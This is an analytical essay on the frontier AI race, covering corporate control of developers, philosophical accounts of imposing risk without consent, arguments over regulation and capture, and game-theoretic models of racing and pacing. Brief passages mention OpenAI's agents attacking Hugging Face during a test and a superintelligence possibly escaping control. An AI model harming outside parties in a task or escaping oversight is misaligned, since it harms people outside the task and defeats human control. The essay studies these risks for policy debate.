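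At OpenAI, the nonprofit Foundation owns only 26% of the commercial company but appoints and removes all of its directors. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) describes a special share that would let the Foundation keep this power even if it sold its stake. The Foundation is meant to oversee the business, but many people sit on both boards. OpenAI has made some effort to separate them. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. Altman or someone acting for him makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the safety committee intervenes.

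In total, sixteen people and the directors of one foundation have formal control of the five leading American developers. The sixteen are Musk, Zuckerberg, Page, Brin, seven founders and five trustees. "A few people" is accurate for these companies but less so for the Chinese laboratories, because the Chinese government has powers over them that no American official has over Meta.

Formal control can also fail when a board tries to use it. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors pressed heavily for his return, and four days later he was back. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than a safety concern, so nobody has yet seen a board try to stop a dangerous model. But the episode suggests that staff and investors who want to continue can overrule directors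 who have the legal right to stop them. Critics who worry about a few people deciding may find this worse, since it would mean that even those few cannot easily decide to stop.

Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, gives some reason not to simply copy the governance of ordinary companies, because most of the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis had met the standards of good governance on paper. Even a perfectly run company would have the consent of only its own shareholders.

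### When it is wrong to impose a risk

Suppose somebody plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger. The gun does not go off, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would still think the player had wronged the stranger, so it seems imposing a risk can be wrong even when no harm follows. But if every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could drive a car or light a stove in a block of flats. So a workable principle has to distinguish the roulette player from the driver.

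In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates anyone's rights. He could not find a natural cut-off. One alternative is to let people impose risks on others if they compensate anyone they hurt. Nozick saw that this works badly for grave harms, because people would live in fear even if they were sure of being compensated, and because nobody can compensate the dead. It fails completely for extinction, because no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

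The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different test in his 2003 paper *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. He assumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right gives way when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers pass this test because they endanger each other about equally and nearly everyone benefits from having roads. The roulette player fails it because the sleeper gets nothing from the game.

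Frontier AI does not fit either case neatly. Altman may be putting a farmer in Kenya in danger, while the farmer poses no comparable danger to him. Yet the farmer might gain a great deal from better medicine or cheaper advice. On Hansson's test, then, the developers could justify the risk either by getting the farmer's consent or by showing that the farmer comes out ahead and has a fair share of the benefits, though nobody is currently obliged to show this.

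A related idea in political philosophy, usually called the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This doesn't give each person a veto. Someone who votes against a new airport and loses has had a say, and may then have to put up with the noise. The principle is therefore much more practical than requiring every individual's consent, which is why the fifth step in the critics' argument allows a public body to give permission.

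### Traffic and power stations

One objection is that societies routinely impose deadly risks on people. Roads and power stations kill bystanders who never agreed to the risk, yet few people think drivers or electricity companies are acting illegitimately.

One difference is the size of the risk. Road crashes kill about 40,000 of roughly 340 million Americans a year, or a little over 1 in 1,000 in a decade. Hubinger's estimate for AI is at least 1 in 10 over a decade, more than eighty times as high. The comparison is rough, because the road figure comes from counting deaths and Hubinger's is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. If the true figure for AI were as low as the road figure, this objection would be much stronger.

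Power stations are also a poor example for the developers because the public has a procedure for accepting them. An American company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor, and the law lets people who live nearby request a hearing. Since 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal has been that, for people living near a reactor, the risk of being killed promptly by an accident there should be no more than a thousandth of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Critics of the AI companies want something similar. Casar complains that cutting-edge AI "is less regulated than the average food truck".

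Most of the rules for cars came after cars did, and developers could argue that AI can follow the same order. This worked for cars because each crash killed only a few people and the survivors learned from it. Early mistakes with AI may be just as instructive. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage and alarmed a lot of people. But humanity can keep learning from accidents only if it survives every one, and Hubinger and Coxon are not sure that it will.

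### Permission from elected governments

A more serious objection is that the companies have permission, because elected governments know what the companies are doing and have not stopped them. In a free country people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and nobody asked voters to approve the smartphone. Trump won an election, has heard the warnings, and has decided that falling behind China is the greater danger. Sanders told the Senate in December 2026 that Congress "is allowing that product to be developed" without basic safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He meant this as a criticism, but a defender of the companies could quote it as proof that they have permission.

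Critics reply that Congress's failure to act does not amount to permission. Congress may be silent because its members do not understand the technology or cannot agree on a bill, or because the industry spends money on election campaigns. Companies can usually sell products without prior approval, but legislatures have also made exceptions. A new medicine is illegal until a regulator approves it, because lawmakers wanted dangerous medicines to be identified before they killed people. The case for requiring approval seems stronger for a technology that might kill everybody than for a new medicine that treats a minor ailment.

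This reply gives voters a good reason to change the law, but it does less to show that the companies are acting illegitimately in the meantime. A drug company that sold an untested medicine in 1900 was acting dangerously but legally, and the fault lay partly with Congress. The objection would be stronger if Congress debated Sanders's bill, which he plans to reintroduce in January 2027, and voted it down. An elected body would then have considered the risk and accepted it for Americans, though someone in Kenya could still object that no American senator represents them.

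### Consent by buying

Hundreds of millions of people use AI products and many of them pay. Perhaps they have agreed to the risk by buying.

Buying a product shows at most that buyers accept its risks to themselves. The danger in dispute comes mainly from training and running future systems, and it falls equally on people who have never used a chatbot. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. The danger that a developer's speed creates for others is a hazard externality, which the developer doesn't count because it falls on others. Sales can't count as consent to this danger, because most of the people at risk take no part in them.

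Even customers' agreement means little unless they could avoid the danger by refusing. David Hume made this point in 1748 against philosophers who thought that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that we might as well claim that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Customers can cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, but that would not protect them from a superintelligence.

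Sales do show that people find today's products useful, so a critic should not claim that the public wants nothing to do with AI. Several of the Statement's signatories, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, say they want more AI tools for particular jobs such as medicine and object only to superintelligence.

### When the majority is wrong

The last objection is that majorities make mistakes, which can harm other people. Voters might block a safe technology because a film frightened them, or a healthy majority might delay a cure that a sick minority needs. Someone dying of a disease that AI could cure within ten years has not agreed to wait twenty, so a ban also imposes a risk without consent.

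Critics can partly answer the worry about mistakes. Under the Statement, the public could not approve something that scientists consider unsafe, but it could mistakenly refuse something they consider safe, and that refusal would stand.

Another answer is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. But someone who blocks an ambulance's path is doing more than failing to help, and a government that bans a line of research seems to be doing something similar. Critics can also argue that a delay only postpones the benefits, whereas extinction would end them permanently. This argument is strong for humanity as a whole, but it is very little comfort to a patient who would die during a ten-year delay.

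Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own protection should compensate those who lose by the ban. For example, an epileptic who is forbidden to drive should get help paying for taxis. On the same reasoning, a public that banned superintelligence would owe something to the people who had most to gain from it, perhaps large public spending on narrower AI for medical research. The plan that Sanders and Casar have outlined includes no such compensation. Its ban on superintelligence is also permanent, so the objection applies more strongly to their plan than to the Statement, whose ban would end once both of its conditions had been met.

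Majority rule also has the opposite problem, which critics mention less often. Suppose that 60% of voters were happy to accept a 10% chance of extinction in exchange for riches. Many people, certainly including Yudkowsky and Soares, would deny that this gave the majority the right to gamble with the lives of the other 40%. Anyone who agrees thinks that some risks are too large for a vote to authorise, and should base their case on the size of the danger.

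### Whose consent, and in what form

If AI could kill people everywhere, the all-affected principle implies that everyone in the world should have a say in decisions about it. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in a 2007 paper, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, that the principle would give almost everyone on Earth a vote on almost everything. Nobody can know who will be affected by a decision until it has been made, so the only safe course is to include everybody who might be. Most people find that absurd for a local bus route, but it is much less absurd for superintelligence, which might affect everyone.

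Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and even critics of the race sometimes forget the rest. When the Future of Life Institute released the Statement, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre said that no developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK" and that the institute had done so, but it had polled only Americans.

A competing view holds that only the people who must obey a decision should have a say in it, not everyone who feels its effects. On this view, Americans may decide what American companies do because American law binds those companies, and foreigners must rely on their own governments to negotiate for them. The world already treats air pollution and nuclear weapons roughly this way. This approach is far more practical, but it gives people in small countries almost no influence and leaves Chinese citizens represented by a government they did not elect. In April 2026,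 Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, described existing international efforts as "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

The public could give or refuse its consent through a statute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would refuse it, with up to 20 years in prison for anyone who breaks the ban. How much a ban covers depends on how it defines superintelligence. The signatories of the Statement have in mind systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The Act would ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that some products already on sale do this. Voters who support banning the systems described in the Statement might be surprised by how much more the Act covers.

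A licensing body could decide case by case. Sanders and Casar also propose a cabinet-level agency, and advanced development would stop until the agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The public would consent indirectly, by electing the people who create and supervise the agency, as it does with medicines and reactors. But while a drug regulator can look at trials in a few thousand patients, nobody can run a trial to see whether a superintelligence would escape. The agency would therefore have to rely on experts who disagree with one another, many of whom have worked for the companies it would be judging.

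A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who hear evidence over several weekends and then make recommendations. Ireland used one, with 99 members and a chair, to consider its abortion ban, which voters repealed in a 2018 referendum. Members have time to learn about the subject, which matters because people cannot meaningfully consent to something they do not understand. A citizens' assembly is also the only one of the three methods that organisers have tried worldwide. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, discussed climate change. It could not bind any government, and neither could an assembly on superintelligence unless the governments of the countries building it agreed in advance to follow the assembly's recommendations.

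## The case that speed and competition do more good than harm

Some opponents of a slowdown would want AI developers to work fast and compete hard even if China and every rival developer offered to stop. Some think delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Others trust competition more than regulation, or suspect that the companies asking for restraint expect to profit from it.

### Deaths during a delay

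The investor Marc Andreessen made the first argument bluntly in October 2023, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Earlier that year he had predicted that AI would also speed up economic growth and raise wages, so a delay would cost people income too. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds benefits that nobody can list yet, and warns against blocking uses of AI "that we could not even imagine in 2026". (A critic could say the same about the dangers.)

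The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much risk these gains would justify, which Andreessen did not do. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so not developing it is dangerous too.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and makes three assumptions:

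- The average person alive today has about 40 years left.
- If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy is then 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.
- If it goes badly, which has probability *x*, everyone dies immediately.

Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. If people would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 years if it goes well, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to people's lives, which lowers the limit to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

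People can also reasonably refuse a gamble that lengthens their lives on average. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His later models include this aversion to risk, as well as safety research that reduces the danger over time. In these models, it is mostly best to launch at once when the initial risk is low and to wait when it is higher, though usually for less than ten years.

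In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it to wide use. Researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they would have the real system to study. But the pause would come when the leading company was about to win and its rivals were close behind, which is when it would find it hardest to stop. Anyone persuaded by Bostrom's numbers therefore has a reason to want a common rule in place before then.

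The models probably also overestimate the harm of a short delay. They use a constant death rate, which for a life expectancy of 40 years means that 1 person in 40 dies each year. In reality, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 1 in 130. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range, and the aim is for as many people as possible to live to see a successful launch. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if safety work cuts the risk below about 7.7% at the models' death rate, or below about 9.3% at the real one.

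Bostrom counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and he argued in 2003 that giving those generations equal weight could justify a very long delay. In a preface to the online-forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says a full answer would have to include factors he left out.

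The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a developer would be operating on everybody. By Bostrom's own reasoning, old, ill or poor people should want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, so no date would suit everyone. Yet some older people do not want to hurry. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and hopes to reach 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent".

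Bostrom accepts that waiting much longer for superintelligence could make sense if narrower AI or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing, because fewer people would die in the meantime. This strengthens the case for funding narrower medical AI during a ban, although nobody yet knows which diseases only a superintelligence could cure.

### What competition can punish

Competition has visible benefits for customers. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens sent to GPT-4, then its best model. By August 2024 it charged $2.50 for the newer GPT-4o. Better engineering explains much of that fall, but competition probably helped push OpenAI to pass the savings on to customers. OpenAI matched Anthropic's newly reduced prices when it launched its flagship in November 2026, as companies in a competitive market normally do.

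Power is also less concentrated when several companies compete than when one or two dominate. Andreessen says Biden administration officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", and that they would protect those companies from competition, according to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026). This is his own account of private meetings, and he invests in start-ups. Still, anyone who fears concentrated power has a good reason to oppose such an arrangement, even though extra competitors add to the danger in some formal models of races.

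David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argues that competition also makes products safer. In a post of 13 September 2026, quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, and that a company whose product enabled a destructive cyberattack would face enormous claims for damages. He reasoned that after the attack on Hugging Face, customers would want OpenAI and Anthropic to trade some raw power for reliability. He told both companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but he objected to making everyone else do so by law.

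Competition discourages faults that customers notice, since a business will drop a model that deletes its files. But EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) recalls that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing lost orders and billions of dollars, but only after the crashes had revealed what the company knew.

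Customers have even less reason to punish harm that falls on strangers. Hugging Face was not the customer in OpenAI's test, and someone choosing between chatbots might reasonably prefer the more capable one even if its maker's agents had harmed another company. Damages claims are meant to make the company pay for harm to outsiders, but they cannot do so fully when the harm exceeds what the company owns. If a cyberattack cost $500 billion and the company responsible had $100 billion, other people would bear four-fifths of the loss, and the company would have no financial reason to guard against that part.

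### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes for 40 years and never approved a new major airline. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). Amodei rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025). In August 2026 Sacks called proposals for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

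Rules can help a large company whatever its motives, so the argument does not require Amodei to be lying. Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year. That is half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million, but only 0.04% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes a related tactic, raising rivals' costs. Anthropic volunteers to admit outside evaluators and asks governments to make its competitors do the same, which would impose on them a burden it has already accepted.

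Critics also question who would conduct the evaluations. Amodei has named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the kind of group he wants. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties are a good reason to let a public body choose the evaluators, but they do not show that any of METR's findings are false.

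The suspicion extends beyond Trump's allies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want the solution to come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warns that the safety rules the company favours could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026). His warning deserves some extra weight because an oligopoly that included Anthropic would probably make him money.

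Economists call the kind of alliance that critics describe "Baptists and bootleggers". Bruce Yandle observed that both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws shut their competitors. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, applies this to AI and accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, though their sincerity would not stop large companies from benefiting from regulation.

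The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. Capture usually develops over years and mostly out of public view, he argues, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in public and much of the public distrusts the industry. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), which summarises his view, also gives an example that both sides could use. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it. Those worried about capture could point out that the company had been drafting law in private, and Tabarrok could reply that publicity made it back down.

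Tabarrok's point is more convincing about passing a law than about enforcing one. Once Congress has created an agency, many lobbyists but few voters will follow the technical details. Waiting to legislate may not prevent this. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers and an industry that is becoming a new interest group. If AI companies gain political influence as they grow, rules that Congress writes in five years could suit them better than rules it writes now.

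A slowdown could also help the companies that are behind. Townhall puts Meta's open models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best closed ones. A rule that slowed only the most capable models would let Meta close that gap sooner. But the rule would hurt start-ups if it also made them pay for audits of much weaker systems. Whether a law protects incumbents therefore depends especially on which models it covers and how much compliance costs.

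The history of air travel suggests that competition and strict safety rules can coexist. In 1978 Congress voted to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares, but it kept the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety rules. Fares fell and flying became safer. Sacks objects that the FAA takes years to approve new products, which would be a serious drawback in a field that changes every few months. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

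Many of those who make the charge have interests of their own. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policies the biggest threat to start-ups, which their firm invests in. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everybody in the race. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that anyone who wanted to develop it safely should do so in the open. Huang also claimed that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build the technology, which Amodei denied.

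People who stand to gain from warning about AI can still be right. Goble writes in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (2026) that "a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist." Sacks himself said in May 2025 that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, although he thought people were exaggerating it. Some people with less to gain are also worried, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger.

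### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the race matters less than most of these people suppose. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly. A new method has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings instead of replacing only the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades too.

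If so, a company that develops a capability six months early gains only a modest advantage, and everyone else has time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition can make companies careless, as it did in meatpacking and on steamboats, and they point out that regulation dealt with this industry by industry. They therefore worry more about careless uses of AI than about a race to invent better methods, and they would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build the technology.

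Slow adoption gives less protection against harm that happens before anyone adopts the product. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which did not depend on hospitals or factories reorganising to use them. AI companies also adopt their own inventions unusually quickly, and Amodei thinks this is why progress has sped up. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security measures can prevent many attacks like the one on Hugging Face. That is reasonable for the July attack, but applying it to future attacks assumes that defences will improve at least as fast as the agents.

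Their view also weakens Andreessen's argument. If hospitals and employers will take decades to make full use of AI, delaying a better model by a few months would postpone few cures and little income. An opponent of slowing down cannot easily claim both that AI will soon end ageing and that it will spread as slowly as electricity did.

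## How models explain a race that no firm wants

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every other competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard among people who seem to want it.

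The prisoner's dilemma gives one explanation, but it assumes the payoffs, so it cannot show whether developers actually face them. Since 2013, several groups of researchers have tried to derive the payoffs from more basic factors, such as how dangerous speed is, how much a head start is worth, and what each company can see of its rivals. In the older models, a company gains speed by skipping safety work, while in the models from 2026 it takes its usual precautions but moves ahead before safety research has caught up.

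### Giving up safety to stay in front

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can cut its safety precautions to improve its chance of winning. The model's Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. According to the abstract, extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises when teams know more about each other, which the abstract describes as surprising.

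A small race with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Each team has a skill between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the chance that its AI works without a disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing one. The teams are as hostile as they can be, meaning that each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

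Suppose nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. With *N* equal teams, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning. Giving up 0.01 of safety raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01, but makes winning worth 0.01 less. The gain is 0.01 times the team's level of safety, and the loss is 0.01 times its chance of winning, so these balance when safety equals 1/*N*. Two teams would therefore choose 0.5, with a 50% risk of disaster, while five would choose 0.2, with an 80% risk. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making the prize more dangerous.

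Now suppose every team knows all the teams' skills, and the best team is 0.2 ahead of the next. The second team would cut its safety almost to zero if that put it in front. To be sure of winning, the leader can therefore have a safety of at most 0.2, the size of its lead, and the risk is 80%. With a lead of 0.9, it could be very careful. But two teams with random skills are only a third apart on average, so the average risk is 67%, compared with 50% when they knew nothing. With five teams it is 83%, up from 80%. Knowledge makes a close race more dangerous because every team can see that a small cut in safety would change the winner.

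Hostility matters for a similar reason. If the trailing team valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the leader with a 0.2 advantage could raise its safety to 0.4 before the trailing team had any reason to undercut it. The early OpenAI email about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship" expresses the kind of hostility that makes such a race more dangerous. OpenAI's old promise to help a careful leader would have reduced that danger.

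The weakest assumption is that every team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. Real developers can watch a rival for months, speed up when it does, and slow down if the rival agrees to do the same. A model in which each team chooses only once cannot represent promises between teams, because no team can react when another breaks one.

### When carelessness spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds in a simulated population of 100 developers. Pairs race for a prize, and developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff to take precautions and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys everything it has gained.

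When the prize is large and close, income along the way hardly matters. Suppose that skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of losing its winnings, and that the prize is worth 1 per round of safe work. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner but keep their winnings only 40% of the time, so each gets 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.3. If only one developer is unsafe, it wins the whole prize but keeps it only 40% of the time, so it gets 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6, and the safe one gets nothing. The table gives the result for the developer named at the left.

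| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with carelessness in place of racing.

The same sums work for any speed and risk. Everyone being safe is better than everyone being unsafe when 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*), which means that *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. To see which behaviour spreads, imagine a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it is safe, its two possible results add up to 1/2. If it is unsafe, they add up to *s*(1 − *p*) × 3/2. Carelessness therefore spreads when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). Putting the two conditions together, developers become unsafe even though they would all do better by being safe when

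1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

For a speed of 1.5, this band runs from 33% to 78%. Han and colleagues call it the dilemma zone, and they think regulating a close race would help only there. Below 33%, the developers gain on average from taking the risk. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that they choose to be careful without a regulator.

Being safe is the best reply to a safe rival only at the top of the band. At a risk of 70%, an unsafe developer racing a safe one gets 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would get by being safe too. A lack of trust is then the only obstacle to both being safe. Unsafe development still spreads, because a safe developer that races an unsafe one loses everything.

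With five developers, the band stretches from 33% to 94%, because a single careless developer can beat four careful ones to the prize. Han and colleagues also added developers that start safely and then copy their rival's previous move. Such retaliation often sustains cooperation in long games, but here it doesn't change the outcome when the prize is close, because the careless developer still reaches it first.

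When the prize is far away, however, regular income matters more than winning, and safe developers usually prevail. In some cases they are more careful than is good for their average income, and Han and colleagues suggest that a regulator should encourage them to take more risk. The same model could therefore support opposite advice, depending on whether one expects superintelligence in two years or in forty.

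That advice depends on measuring the collective good by the developers' average payoff, which is odd. With a speed of 1.5 and a 30% risk of disaster, universal carelessness counts as the best outcome. This is reasonable if the disaster is a failed product, but not if it kills bystanders. Han and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster also hurts the other competitors, and the band for a close race stayed the same, but no version includes harm to people outside the race. Including that harm would make safety collectively better at much lower risks, so the dilemma would start well below 33%.

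Learning by imitation also requires many races, so that players can copy the survivors, but there may be only one race to superintelligence. Researchers have since tested a version of the game with human players, who can think ahead instead of copying.

### Slowing down without an enforcer

In September 2026, twelve days after Amodei called for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms could slow to a safe pace without government help. In their model, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate λ called the hazard, and permanently end both firms'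 profits.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's rises. The firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*. Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety. Each firm's profit then grows at α − β if both race, and at *g*(α − β) if both pace, moving exactly as fast as safety.

A stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. A constant hazard works like extra discounting, because the profits might end at any moment. So the two options are worth:

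- Both pace: 1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)]
- Both race: 1 / [*r* + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is at least as good when the bottom of its fraction is no larger than the other, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing together, and the right side is the growth they give up. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoff at 0.5. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 1/2.3, or about 0.43, so the firms prefer to race. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.34, so both prefer to pace.

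But a firm can prefer that both firms slow down and still refuse to go first. When they slow down together, each loses some of its own growth but also suffers less from its rival's. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − *g*)α without suffering any less from its rival's growth. With the same numbers, it loses 1, twice as much as it would if both slowed down.

At a hazard below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing, and they race. Above 1, racing no longer sustains itself, because a leader at the edge of safety gains by holding back for a while even if its rival does not. Between the two cutoffs, both firms race if each expects the other to race, and both can pace if each expects the other to pace. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in this middle range where a leader that slows down against a determined racer gets 0.3396 and one that races gets 0.3448. That difference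 of about 1.5% is enough to keep a profit-seeking firm racing, even though two level firms that paced together would get 0.40 each.

In the middle range, the firms can keep pacing without a law or fine. Each paces as long as the other does, under the threat that both will race forever if either breaks away. Hassabis and Amodei could both have meant what they said in January and still have been right to keep racing, if each expected the other to do so.

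Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to its speed. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A pledge to pace is also more useful if the firms make it before they are far above the level of safety. After that, they would lose growth and face danger during the long wait for safety to catch up, and they may prefer to keep racing.

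This argument assumes that both firms can see a line between safe and unsafe capability, and that the line advances at the same speed whatever they do. No such line exists for frontier AI. Developers who disagreed about what was safe might each see the other's pacing as racing, and the threat meant to prevent a race would then start one. Fudenberg and Koh also model a disaster only as lost profit. They point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the wider losses, so their model is probably too pessimistic on this point.

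### What firms can see of each other

A threat to retaliate works only if somebody notices the cheating. Developers often use a model internally for some time before the public learns what it can do, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a capability and revealing it. During the delay, a firm can race unseen and build a lead that remains even if the rival then races in response.

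The less dangerous firms think the technology is, the faster they need to catch one another racing for pacing to survive. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts the longest delay pacing can survive at about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit drops to about 0.09. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison is meaningful. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm has its own reasons not to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators of the kind Amodei has proposed could shorten the delay.

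The information has a different use here than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is why the two findings look opposed. In Armstrong's race, teams learn how close they are and then choose once, so they know how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and can speed up if a rival does, so the information makes a promise enforceable. Unfortunately, an evaluator who can tell that a company has broken its promise can usually also tell how far ahead it is. Reporting only whether each company has kept to an agreed limit might preserve most of the benefit while revealing less about who is winning.

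In *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, a firm that stops advancing the technology can never start again, though it keeps earning from what it has built. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the technology never passes a certain level. At that level, a firm would choose to stop even if it believed its rival would advance no further. Either firm can safely stop there, because the other will see it and stop too.

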